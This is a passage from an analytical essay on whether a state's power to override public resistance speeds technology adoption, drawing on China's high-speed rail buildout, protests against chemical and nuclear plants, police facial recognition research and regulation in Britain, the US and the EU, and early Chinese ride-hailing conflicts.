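Chinese engineers also avoided some conflicts by often putting track on viaducts, which take up less farmland and displace fewer people than embankments. The government found it worthwhile to spend heavily on viaducts even though it could simply have taken the land. The World Bank's *Cost of High Speed Rail in China One Third Lower* (2014) put their price at 57 to 73 million yuan per kilometer, a large part of the cost of a line.

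### Credit, careers and standard parts

For each line, the national railway and the provincial government usually set up a joint company. The owners put in about half the money and borrowed the rest, mostly from domestic banks such as the state-owned China Development Bank. Provinces often contributed land as their share, which gave local governments a stake in the railway and made them responsible for clearing the route.

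Under the 2004 plan, China expected to invest $12–15 billion a year in railways. By 2008 it was spending $45 billion a year, and the stimulus raised planned spending to $90 billion a year for the next two years, according to a World Bank evaluation of the line from Nanning to Guangzhou. That line cost slightly less than its budget of 41 billion yuan and cut a journey of more than ten hours to about three. Sixth Tone's *What the Railway Lobby Reveals About China's Political System* (2022) puts total railway spending over nearly two decades at more than 10 trillion yuan, or $1.5 trillion.

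A private lender would have refused many of these loans. Lawrence and colleagues found that 350 km/h lines carrying more than 40 million passengers a year could pay their running costs and their debts. But many lines carry 10 to 15 million, so their fares barely cover the cost of trains and maintenance and will repay none of their debt for years. For the network as it stood in 2015, they estimated a financial return of 6 percent, about the same as the railway's borrowing costs, and an economic return of 8 percent once they counted benefits such as time saved. China had already built many of the busiest routes by then, and it has since more than doubled the network.

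State credit shields officials from taxpayers who might object to the debt, but like other industrial subsidies, it does not in itself override public resistance.

Officials also had career reasons to build, because superiors decide whether a mayor is promoted. Spending on transport improved a mayor's chances of promotion between 2000 and 2009, while spending on the environment reduced them, according to a study that Zuo summarizes in *Investment in environmental projects lowers mayors' career prospects, study finds*. *Cohorts, Competition and Construction* (Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang, 2022) found that officials with fewer rivals for promotion relied on real estate and on taking rural land. Construction and GDP grew faster under these officials, but they invested less in education, public transport and health. The political scientist Zhenhuan Lei found that politically connected cities were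 more likely to win projects from the 2008 stimulus and also built up more public debt.

High-speed rail may not have helped local officials' careers. Patel (2026), in *High-speed rail construction and political incentives in China*, compared cities that won approval for an intercity line with cities that did not and found no significant effect on the promotion of mayors or party secretaries. About 41 percent of mayors won promotion within three years in any case, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of several percentage points. Patel's data come partly from Wikipedia, so this is weak evidence. Lei and Junlong Zhou, whose earlier research Patel used as a model, found that subways did help mayors win promotion. One possible reason for the difference is that mayors have often left the post before the high-speed trains start running.

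Even so, cities lobbied for high-speed rail. Patel describes years of negotiation and cities that keep offices in Beijing to press their case, although they must pay for much of the land and the stations. Sometimes residents demanded a line too. Chen reported in *Residents demand railway pass through their Sichuan county, not Deng's hometown* that thousands of people marched in Linshui, a county in Sichuan, in May 2015 because they had heard that a planned line would pass through Deng Xiaoping's hometown instead of theirs. According to VOA, the county government said that 38 civilians and more than 30 police officers were injured and that police detained 60 people. A resident told Yang, in *Dozens Injured, Detained in Pitched Battle Over Railway in China's Sichuan*, that the government was "locking down any news about this incident."

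The police in Linshui used force against people who wanted the technology, so the repression settled the route but did nothing to spread rail. A month earlier, riot police had fired tear gas at villagers near another high-speed line, in Guangdong. According to *Guangdong anti-graft activists held after clashes on high-speed rail line* (2015), those protesters accused officials of corruption. Both protests were over who would gain from a railway, and neither group is known to have opposed high-speed rail itself.

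Once a line had land and money, standard designs made it quick and cheap to build. From 2007 the railway ministry prescribed the same procedures for every project. Contractors cast bridge beams in factories that they moved from one line to the next, which spread the cost of the machinery. Project managers usually stayed from start to finish, and at one construction company they could earn a bonus of up to 150 percent of their basic salary. Construction usually began less than a year after the main feasibility study started. Lawrence and colleagues regard standardization as a key factor in the low costs, though they acknowledge that Chinese labor is also cheaper. They also credit the steady flow of projects, which made it worthwhile for suppliers to invest.

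### The engineering state and the lawyerly society

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who spent six years in China, gives a political explanation for this achievement in *Breakneck* (2025). In *Empire of Engineers*, an excerpt from the book, Wang (2025) calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society." He argues that engineers like to build, while the lawyers who fill the American elite are good at obstruction. By 2002, all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the top of the Communist Party, had trained as engineers. Since 1980, he notes, China has built a highway system twice as long as America's and a high-speed rail network 20 times as extensive as Japan's.

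The comparison with California made the argument famous. According to a review of the book in Advisor Perspectives (2025), California's voters approved a high-speed line between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2008, the same year China began one between Beijing and Shanghai. China finished in three years for $36 billion. Seventeen years after the vote, California was still building only a small segment, which might open in 2033, and the whole line was expected to cost $138 billion. The cost per kilometer is about $27 million in China and $170 million in California.

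Wang does not recommend the Chinese system. Wang argues that because so few people take part in politics, the government can change direction fast but can also "drag nearly the entire population into crisis" when it is wrong. Examples include the one-child policy, the long zero-Covid lockdowns and the 2021 campaign against property developers and technology companies. Wang wants Americans to recover the ability to build and Chinese citizens to gain the right to refuse what the state plans for them.

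The Lowy Institute calls comparisons of this kind tendentious, since China is much poorer and at a different stage of development. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025) calls the choice between engineers and lawyers a false dichotomy, because American capitalism depends on law. It adds that Americans had the same worry about Japan forty years ago.

Lawyers were also prominent in American politics in the 1950s and 1960s, when the country built most of its interstate highways. The economists Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the real cost of a mile of interstate more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. The timing fits the growth of what they call "citizen voice", the new environmental laws and court decisions that let residents challenge a project. This is some of the best evidence for the claim because it compares one country with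 itself over time. It suggests that opportunities to block a project matter more than the profession of the people in charge, and that they can raise costs as well as cause delays, since planners add tunnels, noise walls and detours to satisfy objectors.

### Spain and California

Spain is a better test than California because it is a democracy with independent courts and strong regional governments, and it has still built the world's second-longest high-speed rail network.

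| | First line opened | Length open | Kilometers per million people | Cost per kilometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2008 | More than 50,000 km | About 36 | $17–21 million |
| Spain | 1992 | About 4,000 km | About 80 | About €15 million |
| California | None | 0 | 0 | About $170 million (estimate) |

The prices come from different years, so only large differences are meaningful. Spain has more than twice as much high-speed track per person as China and pays about the same per kilometer, despite much higher wages. China's greater power to override resistance therefore cannot be the main reason it builds at a fraction of California's cost.

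The Spanish government has strong legal power over landowners. It can declare that a railway needs land urgently, take possession after paying a deposit, and settle the final price later. Owners can contest the price in court, but construction can go ahead in the meantime. A Spanish farmer is not much better able than a Chinese one to stop a railway by refusing to sell, but has a better chance of fair payment.

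Spain also had political support, money and experience. Governments of both main parties backed the network. The European Court of Auditors calculated in 2018 that Spain had received almost half of all EU grants for high-speed rail since 2000. Spanish engineers moved from one line to the next for three decades, much as Chinese contractors did.

China still built high-speed rail faster than Spain did. Spain finished its first line, from Madrid to Seville, in about five years, but the one from Madrid to Barcelona took more than a decade and opened in 2008. The Barcelona line is less than half as long as the line from Beijing to Shanghai. China's power to clear land and dismiss complaints probably explains some of the difference, as do its larger budgets and workforce. Because China had both advantages, their effects are difficult to separate.

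California lacked most of what Spain had. Voters approved about $10 billion in bonds for a line that planners expected to cost $33 billion, and nobody committed the rest. Towns near San Francisco and farmers in the Central Valley sued, and the rail authority did not complete environmental reviews for nearly the whole route until 2024. But in 2018 the California State Auditor blamed billions of dollars in overruns on the authority's own decision to start construction in 2013, before it had bought enough land or agreed with utility companies on moving their pipes and cables.

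Even if every lawsuit had disappeared in 2009, California would have lacked the money for most of the line and an agency that knew how to build it. Lack of money was the main obstacle for most of the route, and opposition made it worse by raising costs. A government with the power to ignore objectors would still have needed funding and skill like Spain's.

Japan offers a clearer example of a veto that held up a railway. Central Japan Railway planned to open a magnetic-levitation line between Tokyo and Nagoya in 2027. The governor of Shizuoka, a prefecture the line would cross for only a few kilometers without a stop, refused to allow work on a tunnel because it might affect a river. In 2024 the company gave up the 2027 date and said the line would open in 2034 at the earliest. The company had money, technology and decades of experience, so here the lack of permission did limit the pace.

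### The collision at Wenzhou

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou in eastern China. Several carriages fell off the viaduct, and the collision killed 40 people and injured 172.

Lightning had damaged the signaling system on that stretch. The control equipment had a design flaw, so after it failed it kept showing the track as clear although a train was on it. In findings published in December 2011, the State Council's investigators blamed the flawed equipment, the staff who had responded badly to the failure, and the Ministry of Railways, which had let the equipment into service without checking it properly. They held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, the minister who had driven the network's expansion until the party removed him for corruption in February 2011.

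The government first responded with secrecy. Workers buried parts of the wreckage at the site, and many people suspected a cover-up. Rescuers found a two-year-old girl alive about 21 hours after the crash, after officials had said there were no more signs of life. Propaganda officials told newspapers to publish uplifting stories instead of investigating. Some editors pulled finished pages, but others printed criticism anyway, and people posted millions of angry messages on Weibo, a social media site. A state television presenter asked China to slow down. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site five days after the crash and promised an open inquiry.

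The government then slowed down. In August it ordered lower speeds on many lines, suspended approvals of new ones and began safety checks. The ministry had already cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h at the start of July, before the crash, and trains did not return to 350 until 2017. Investment in railways fell by about 30 percent in 2011, and contractors stopped work on many projects because they were not being paid. The ministry's heavy debt and the corruption case, which had made lenders cautious, also contributed to the slowdown. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated the company that runs the trains from the body that regulates them.

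The Wenzhou crash shows that a fast rollout can lose some of the time it saves, because it installs the same untested fault in many places. The 2026 robotaxi outage in Wuhan illustrated the same risk. But the slowdown after Wenzhou was temporary, and by the end of 2013 China had more than 10,000 kilometers of high-speed line, more than the whole European Union. Democracies have had similar disasters. In 2013 about 80 people died near Santiago de Compostela in Spain when a train took a curve at about twice the speed limit, on a stretch without automatic braking that could have stopped it. China differed in its censorship, which failed to contain the anger and gave people another reason not to believe the ministry.

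### Chemical and nuclear plants

Chinese officials have been much less able to impose factories that city residents fear. In 2007 a company was preparing to build a plant in Xiamen, a port in southeastern China, to make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester and plastic bottles. Zhao Yufen, a chemist at the local university, and more than 100 other members of a national advisory body had petitioned the government to move it. Warnings then spread through the city by text message. The city suspended the project at the end of May, but thousands of people still marched on June 1 and 2. They called the march a "stroll" because they had no permit to demonstrate.

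In December the city held public hearings, where most speakers opposed the plant, and the authorities moved it to the Gulei peninsula in the neighboring city of Zhangzhou. People near the new site also protested, with less success. The plant opened in 2013, about five years late, and explosions hit it in July 2013 and April 2015. After the second, officials evacuated nearly 30,000 people. The explosions showed that Xiamen's residents had been right to worry, but the move had shifted the risk to Gulei's fishing villages.

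Officials gave way more quickly after Xiamen. In July 2013 the authorities near Jiangmen, in Guangdong, announced a plan for a $6 billion plant to process uranium and make nuclear fuel. They gave the public ten days to comment as part of a social stability risk assessment. Hundreds of people marched to the city government on July 12, and officials canceled the plant the next day. In August 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang, on the eastern coast, protested against a possible site for a French-designed plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. The city suspended preparatory work four days after the protests began. China has since been building smaller reprocessing plants of its own in the desert of Gansu, far from any large city.

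These retreats held back national production, at least of paraxylene. Protesters also opposed paraxylene plants in cities including Dalian, Ningbo and Kunming, and by 2018 China was importing more than half of the paraxylene it used. Fast-growing demand may explain part of this. Private companies later built huge plants in coastal industrial zones and on an island, and imports fell. Over that decade, the Chinese government probably adopted the technology more slowly than it wanted, despite its enormous power over its citizens.

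Nuclear power in China's interior met a different kind of opposition, from people inside the state who could reach decision-makers. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new reactors. It resumed approvals in 2012, but only for the coast. Three inland projects, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, had already begun preparing their sites, but none received permission to build reactors over the next decade. The government of Wangjiang, a county in Anhui, campaigned openly against the Jiangxi plant, which would have stood just across the Yangtze River. Some senior physicists warned that an accident could contaminate the drinking water of millions of people. China still built reactors on the coast faster than any other country, so the halt affected where nuclear power spread more than whether it did.

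Many other protests failed. In 2005, paramilitary police in Dongzhou, a village in Guangdong, shot at people protesting the seizure of land for a power plant. The government said three villagers died, but residents said the number was much higher. In May 2013, people in Chengdu planned to demonstrate against a refinery in nearby Pengzhou. Police filled the city center, and schools and offices stayed open that weekend to keep people occupied. The refinery began operating the next year. Some concessions did not last. After a large march in Dalian in 2011, the city ordered a paraxylene plant to close and promised to move it, but the plant was producing again within months.

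### When officials give way

In *Collective Resistance in China* (2010), Yongshun Cai argues that whether a protest succeeds depends on how officials weigh the harm to them of conceding against the harm of repression. They are more likely to give in when the demand is easy to meet, and when a protest is large or disruptive enough to attract the media or higher levels of government. Officials can give up a chemical plant that exists only on paper more easily than a half-built railway, which is useless with a gap in it.

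Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li describe another route in *Rightful Resistance in Rural China* (2006). Villagers often quote the central government's own laws and promises against local officials. This divides the state, because leaders in Beijing may prefer punishing a county official to defending one. The Xiamen marchers benefited from such a split, since members of a national body had already objected to the plant and the national environmental agency had called for a new review.

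The best experimental evidence comes from a 2016 study by Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu. They sent requests for help to the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments and randomly varied the wording. Some messages added that the writer might organize a collective protest, and others that the writer might complain to a higher level of government. Each threat made a reply more likely by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Saying that the writer was a loyal party member made no clear difference. The requests concerned a family's difficulty getting welfare benefits, and a reply is not a concession, but the experiment shows that local governments pay attention to the danger of unrest before any happens.

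These findings help explain why railways went ahead and chemical plants did not, and why the same officials who paid farmers a capped price for their fields gave in to the residents of Xiamen. Villagers along a railway lose land in small groups, spread across hundreds of kilometers, and most of them bargain over money. A chemical plant exposes everyone in one city to the risk of the same accident, and many of those people have phones, lawyers and relatives in government. It is also easier to move a plant to another site than to route a railway around farmland.

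The known cases also make protest look more successful than it is. Journalists and scholars hear mostly about large marches in big cities, which are the most likely to win. Nobody has counted the plants that were built without a protest because residents did not know about them or because the police visited the organizers first.

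## Facial recognition in policing

If the power to override public resistance speeds the diffusion of any kind of AI, it should speed facial recognition in policing. The police are the buyers, so the technology can spread without winning over consumers or employers. It also helps officials deal with protests, since police can use it to find the organizers. The people of Xiamen could stop a chemical plant partly because the plant gave officials no such help.

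China installed police facial recognition early and on a very large scale. Democracies have adopted the technology too. London's police plan to run permanent facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, and many American forces search photographs with the same kind of software. It is therefore unclear how much of China's lead came from overriding public resistance.

### From camera to alert

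In a police system, software finds each face in a camera's picture. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on millions of labeled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. Large archives of official photographs and street footage are therefore valuable to the companies that build these systems.

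Police prepare a watch list, which holds the templates of people they are looking for. In live facial recognition, the software compares everyone who passes a camera with everyone on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who looks at both pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page also describes a tool that lets officers photograph someone and check the picture on the spot. Investigators can also search recorded footage after a crime, and laws that restrict live use often do not restrict these searches.

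The threshold determines how often the system is wrong. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by the London and South Wales police in a study published in 2023. At one threshold, with 10,000 people on the watch list, the system recognized 89 percent of listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 of everyone else. If 100,000 people pass the camera and 20 are on the list, the system flags about 18 of the 20 (20 × 0.89) and about 17 people who are not (100,000 ÷ 6,000), so nearly half of its alerts are wrong.

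Raising the threshold removes most false alerts but lets more wanted people go undetected. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses a stricter setting. It reported scanning more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, which led to 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. It examines whether officials buy the technology in response to unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

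The study took its record of unrest from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, about a quarter of them protests. For purchases, the study used 2,997,105 procurement contracts that Chinese governments at every level issued between 2013 and 2019. Matching these to 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software left 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies, and 6,557 with public bodies such as hospitals, schools and state banks. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, in a province of fewer than 40 million.

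Police in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest went with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in contracts. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, which suggests that officials were reacting to events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

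Something else, such as a local boom that brought both quarrels and tax revenue, could have raised unrest and purchases together. The economists used weather to rule this out, because thunder or heavy rain affects how many people turn out but has no obvious connection with a police department's software plans. Weather can only matter when people are ready to protest, so the economists combined 18 local weather measurements with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure called lasso to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

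Purchases also rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations after the unrest that this method predicted. But the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The weather test is therefore better evidence that unrest led to purchases than of how large the effect was.

### Whether the software reduced unrest

Police buy the most facial recognition software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make the software look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues looked at how unrest in each prefecture responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had more software and more cameras together, the effect fell by half or more. Cameras without the software made no measurable difference.

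The economists tested whether good government could explain the result, since well-run prefectures might buy more technology of every kind and also have fewer angry residents. As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis with facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which should not deter protesters. If good government were the real cause, these purchases would also have been associated with less unrest, but their effect was small and statistically insignificant. The main result is not very precise either, and its simplest version is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

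News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors them, and a police force with better surveillance might also be better at keeping a protest out of the news. The economists respond that protests, demands and threats all showed the same pattern, even though they differ in political sensitivity.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how the technology weakens opposition. The unrest in the data concerned many kinds of grievances, and probably few of the events were about cameras. But a system that makes protest harder in general also hinders protest against its own use.

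### The companies that won the contracts

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies after their first contract with a security agency in a prefecture where unrest had just been above the median. Two years later, these companies had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, although the program that sorted products by customer was only 72 percent accurate. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

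Any government contract might help a company by bringing money and connections, so the economists compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a non-security agency in an equally restless place. The security contracts led to nearly 10 more products than the other contracts. After an adjustment for company size and contract value, the gap fell to about 4 products and was no longer statistically significant in one version. The economists consider this adjustment too strict because money is one way a contract helps. They think another is access to police data, such as street video for training the software.

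Companies with security contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start selling abroad. The economists describe this as a tripling, since very few of these companies export. The sample contains only 176 export deals, so a handful of companies could change the result.

The researchers do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. No contract states a political motive, so they inferred motives from the contracts' timing. The new products are mostly improvements, not scientific breakthroughs. Because the researchers studied only facial recognition, they cannot tell whether it drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI.

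The results mainly support the view that the state's own demand, rather than its power to override public resistance, sped diffusion. Officials bought more software when they wanted it more. The data cover only China, so they don't show how quickly a government facing organized objections would have bought the same software. There is almost no record of organized Chinese campaigns against police cameras, but this is hard to interpret because the state can prevent such campaigns.

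### Exports to other governments

In a companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared countries using 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, ahead of the United States with 215.

The economists sorted the buyers by Polity score, a common measure of how democratic a country is, and concentrated on the 100 largest economies. In a year with one standard deviation more unrest than usual, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. The increase came in the year of the unrest, not before. Mature democracies did not buy more from China after unrest, and autocracies did not buy more from the United States. Unrest also did not lead autocracies to import more of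 other advanced technologies. The main estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, though it grows a little after allowing for each country's own trend.

Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The economists do not say that the software caused this. They think governments tightening control probably take several measures at once, and they found a similar pattern in purchases of Chinese weapons. Election quality also declined where such governments bought American surveillance AI in years of high unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

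The records come largely from company announcements, which leave out secret deals and may exaggerate others. American companies might hide sales to dictators more often than Chinese companies do, but the main comparisons held when the economists excluded American exports. A police force may also buy a system and hardly use it.

### British police went ahead of the law

Britain has courts, a free press and well-organized opponents of the technology. Its police have expanded live facial recognition anyway, after a slow start.

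London's police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police began the next year. The early systems were inaccurate. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were wrong. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took the South Wales force to court after its cameras scanned him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of the technology unlawful, because its officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. The force rewrote its policies and resumed in 2022. The ruling interrupted its use for less than two years, and the pandemic had emptied the streets for part of that time.

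The Metropolitan Police then moved from vans to fixed cameras. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch asked the force to stop until Parliament had passed a law on facial recognition, and cited a man police had wrongly arrested after a false match. The force announced cameras for Soho and the West End instead. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if the police cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. The expansion includes the plan for Oxford Street, which Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)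 reported in October.

Results from facial recognition vary a lot by place. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's railway police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests. A force gets little from the technology where few people on its watchlist walk past.

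The British government is now writing the law that critics asked for. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plan on November 4. Under the plan, police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people may be present, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also mentions £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. It reports that crime in Croydon fell 10.5 percent during the pilot compared with the year before, but comparing one district with itself cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes.

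EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) names the Police Reform Bill as the legislation that would introduce these rules. Until Parliament passes them, police work under what the Home Office calls a patchwork of existing law.

Parliament never refused to let British police use facial recognition, so they did not have to override it. Opponents could challenge the technology in court and won once, but the judges demanded better rules rather than a ban. The Home Office says its consultation found strong support for police use. Poor accuracy held the technology back in 2017, and since 2022 funding for vans and cameras has probably mattered more than opposition.

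### American bans and the ways around them

American opponents of facial recognition eventually won bans from more than a dozen local governments. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large city to forbid its police and other departments to use it. Boston followed in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban that September to private businesses that serve the public.

Some US governments that restricted police use of facial recognition soon loosened their rules. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, but in July 2022, with murders rising, the council allowed it for investigating violent crimes. Starting in July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using the technology, but a year later a new law let them use it under state standards.

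Other bans restricted police less than they appeared to. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked neighboring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The city council's 2022 rules did not allow this kind of tracking. The police chief had suspended the alerts shortly before the report.

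City bans also do not bind the federal government. In February 2021, the Minneapolis city council, persuaded by residents, barred the city's police from using facial recognition. In early 2026, federal immigration agents there scanned people's faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

Americans who oppose police surveillance technology can attract police attention. *Crow's Nest* reports that an Orange County center where police agencies share intelligence told officers to monitor people who opposed Flock, a company that sells license-plate cameras. These opponents were speaking at city council meetings, where residents ordinarily try to block such technology.

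The bans slowed the technology in some cities and prevented routine use by those cities' own officers. San Francisco has no equivalent of the Croydon cameras. But opposition in the United States has been strong only in some places, and police in those places could often find someone outside the city to run the search.

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with some exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in a list of serious crimes that carry a possible sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance, and the member state must first pass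 its own law allowing it.

The Act allows searches of recorded footage under looser conditions than live recognition, classing them as high-risk, which brings paperwork and oversight. Crow's Nest reported in October 2026 that French police have been drawing on footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. For a rioter, being recognized a week later may be as bad as being recognized on the spot. The distinction between live and recorded use therefore protects passersby better than it protects protesters.

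In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events like the Budapest Pride march and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition, which many lawyers thought broke the EU's AI Act. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and the police then said they would not punish those who had attended. The government had the technology, a legal basis and a stated wish to use it, but backed down because so many people marched.

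Angela Huyue Zhang's contrast between China and Europe, described in the first section, is correct for live facial recognition cameras. European law has kept them rare, which is evidence that real restrictions can slow a technology. The law has done less to slow investigators' use of facial recognition.

### Recognizing people and predicting threats

The political value of these systems depends on what police use them for. Anastasopoulos and co-author Jie Lian think that AI is good at recognizing people the state already suspects but will never reliably pick out unknown people who may become a threat.

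Their argument is that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a city of a million people has ten real threats, and a prediction system correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It would catch about ten threats and flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only one flag in a thousand would be correct. Better software would make fewer errors, but people change their behavior once they know what it looks for, and lower-level officials may distort the records it learns from in order to please their superiors.

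Police waste their money if they ignore the flags, but acting on them creates grievances. Anastasopoulos describes an example from China, where officials used a color code on each person's phone to control travel during the pandemic. In 2022, after a scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest. This confirmed the suspicion that the system served political ends, and nationwide demonstrations against pandemic controls followed later that year.

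Iran installed cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people demonstrated. By one account, the government survived by killing people, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. Russia had more success recognizing individuals. Police used the Moscow subway's cameras to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his rights, but by then Russia no longer accepted the court's authority.

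These examples fit the Chinese data better than they first appear to. Beraja and colleagues found that police software prevented, on average, about a quarter of the unrest that weather would otherwise have caused. Most of the unrest still occurred, and an average over ordinary local disputes may not apply to a national movement. Facial recognition is probably most useful against small groups with known leaders, because police have the leaders' photographs and enough officers to visit them. Opponents of a camera network would usually be a group of this kind.

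Another objection is that a state can put surveillance beyond the reach of its critics without central control. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including Britain's facial recognition vans and the platform that combines police data in Xinjiang, in western China. They had expected the features that enable abuse to differ by regime, but found them in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. Centralized systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. Systems shared by many bodies also escaped it, because no single body was responsible.

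Six cases, chosen partly because they were publicly documented, cannot show how common this is. But the pattern matches events in New Orleans, where a private group owned the cameras, the police received the alerts and the council had approved neither arrangement. Fragmentation can give objectors more veto points, as it did in San Francisco, or leave them with no one to petition.

### Chinese rules for companies

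Chinese citizens have had more success against companies than against the police. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told its annual pass holders that they would have to enter by face scan instead of fingerprint. Guo Bing, a law lecturer who held a pass, sued. In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160, and in April 2021 a higher court ordered it to delete his fingerprint data as well. Neither court ruled against the park's use of face scans in general.

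Chinese media covered the case widely, and rules followed. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in July 2021 that let people sue businesses for scanning their faces without proper consent. A national privacy law took effect that November. Under rules from the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security that took effect in June 2025, companies may not make facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. They may not install it in private spaces such as hotel rooms and public bathrooms, and they must register with the authorities once they hold the facial data of 100,000 people.

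China's privacy law still allows cameras in public places where public security requires them, and the police largely decide when it does. Enforcement against companies may be lax too, as Zhang argues about Chinese privacy law generally. Even so, the government has legally restricted commercial facial recognition after public complaints, while its own network kept growing. The public disliked both uses, and the state made concessions on the one it needed less.

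In the export study, autocracies and weak democracies were about 4 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given advanced technology, such as robots or genomic products, from a given country, after adjusting for economic size and distance. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about half a point. Beraja and colleagues did not adjust for income per person, so poverty may explain some of the shortfall in other technologies. But if strong power over the public sped up diffusion in general, these governments should have had an advantage in more than the one technology that helps them keep that power.

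State demand for surveillance can still help other kinds of AI indirectly. Chinese companies with security contracts each released about five extra commercial products, including tools for shops, and Chinese AI firms that never won such a contract did not seem to suffer. Those products use the same cameras and training data as the police systems. A delivery robot or a medical chatbot needs different data, and may displace workers whom officials would rather not provoke.

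## Ride-hailing and the taxi strikes

Taxi drivers can organize quickly and stop traffic, which almost nobody in China has done to oppose police cameras. When apps began sending private cars to passengers in 2014, Chinese taxi drivers went on strike or demonstrated in dozens of cities, and many city governments sided with them. The central government legalized the apps nationwide in July 2016, but the cities then wrote their own rules and excluded most of the drivers who had made the apps popular, so this is not a clear case of a state overriding incumbents to spread a technology.

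### Apps before the law

DiDi, now China's largest ride-hailing company, began by matching passengers with licensed taxis, and in July 2014 the Ministry of Transport encouraged such apps. A month later DiDi added private cars. Its American rival Uber had just entered the country, and by mid-2015 both companies were offering cheap rides from ordinary drivers. *Rightful resistance* (Wen, 2023), an Oxford study of how the companies dealt with the government, dates the conflict from the move into private cars.

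Transport officials called the new services "black cars," the Chinese term for unlicensed taxis, and detained or fined thousands of drivers. In March 2015 the transport minister said private cars could never be allowed to offer ride-hailing. The companies kept operating and promised to reimburse drivers for their fines. One DiDi driver sued the transport authority in Jinan over a 20,000-yuan fine, a rare step in China.

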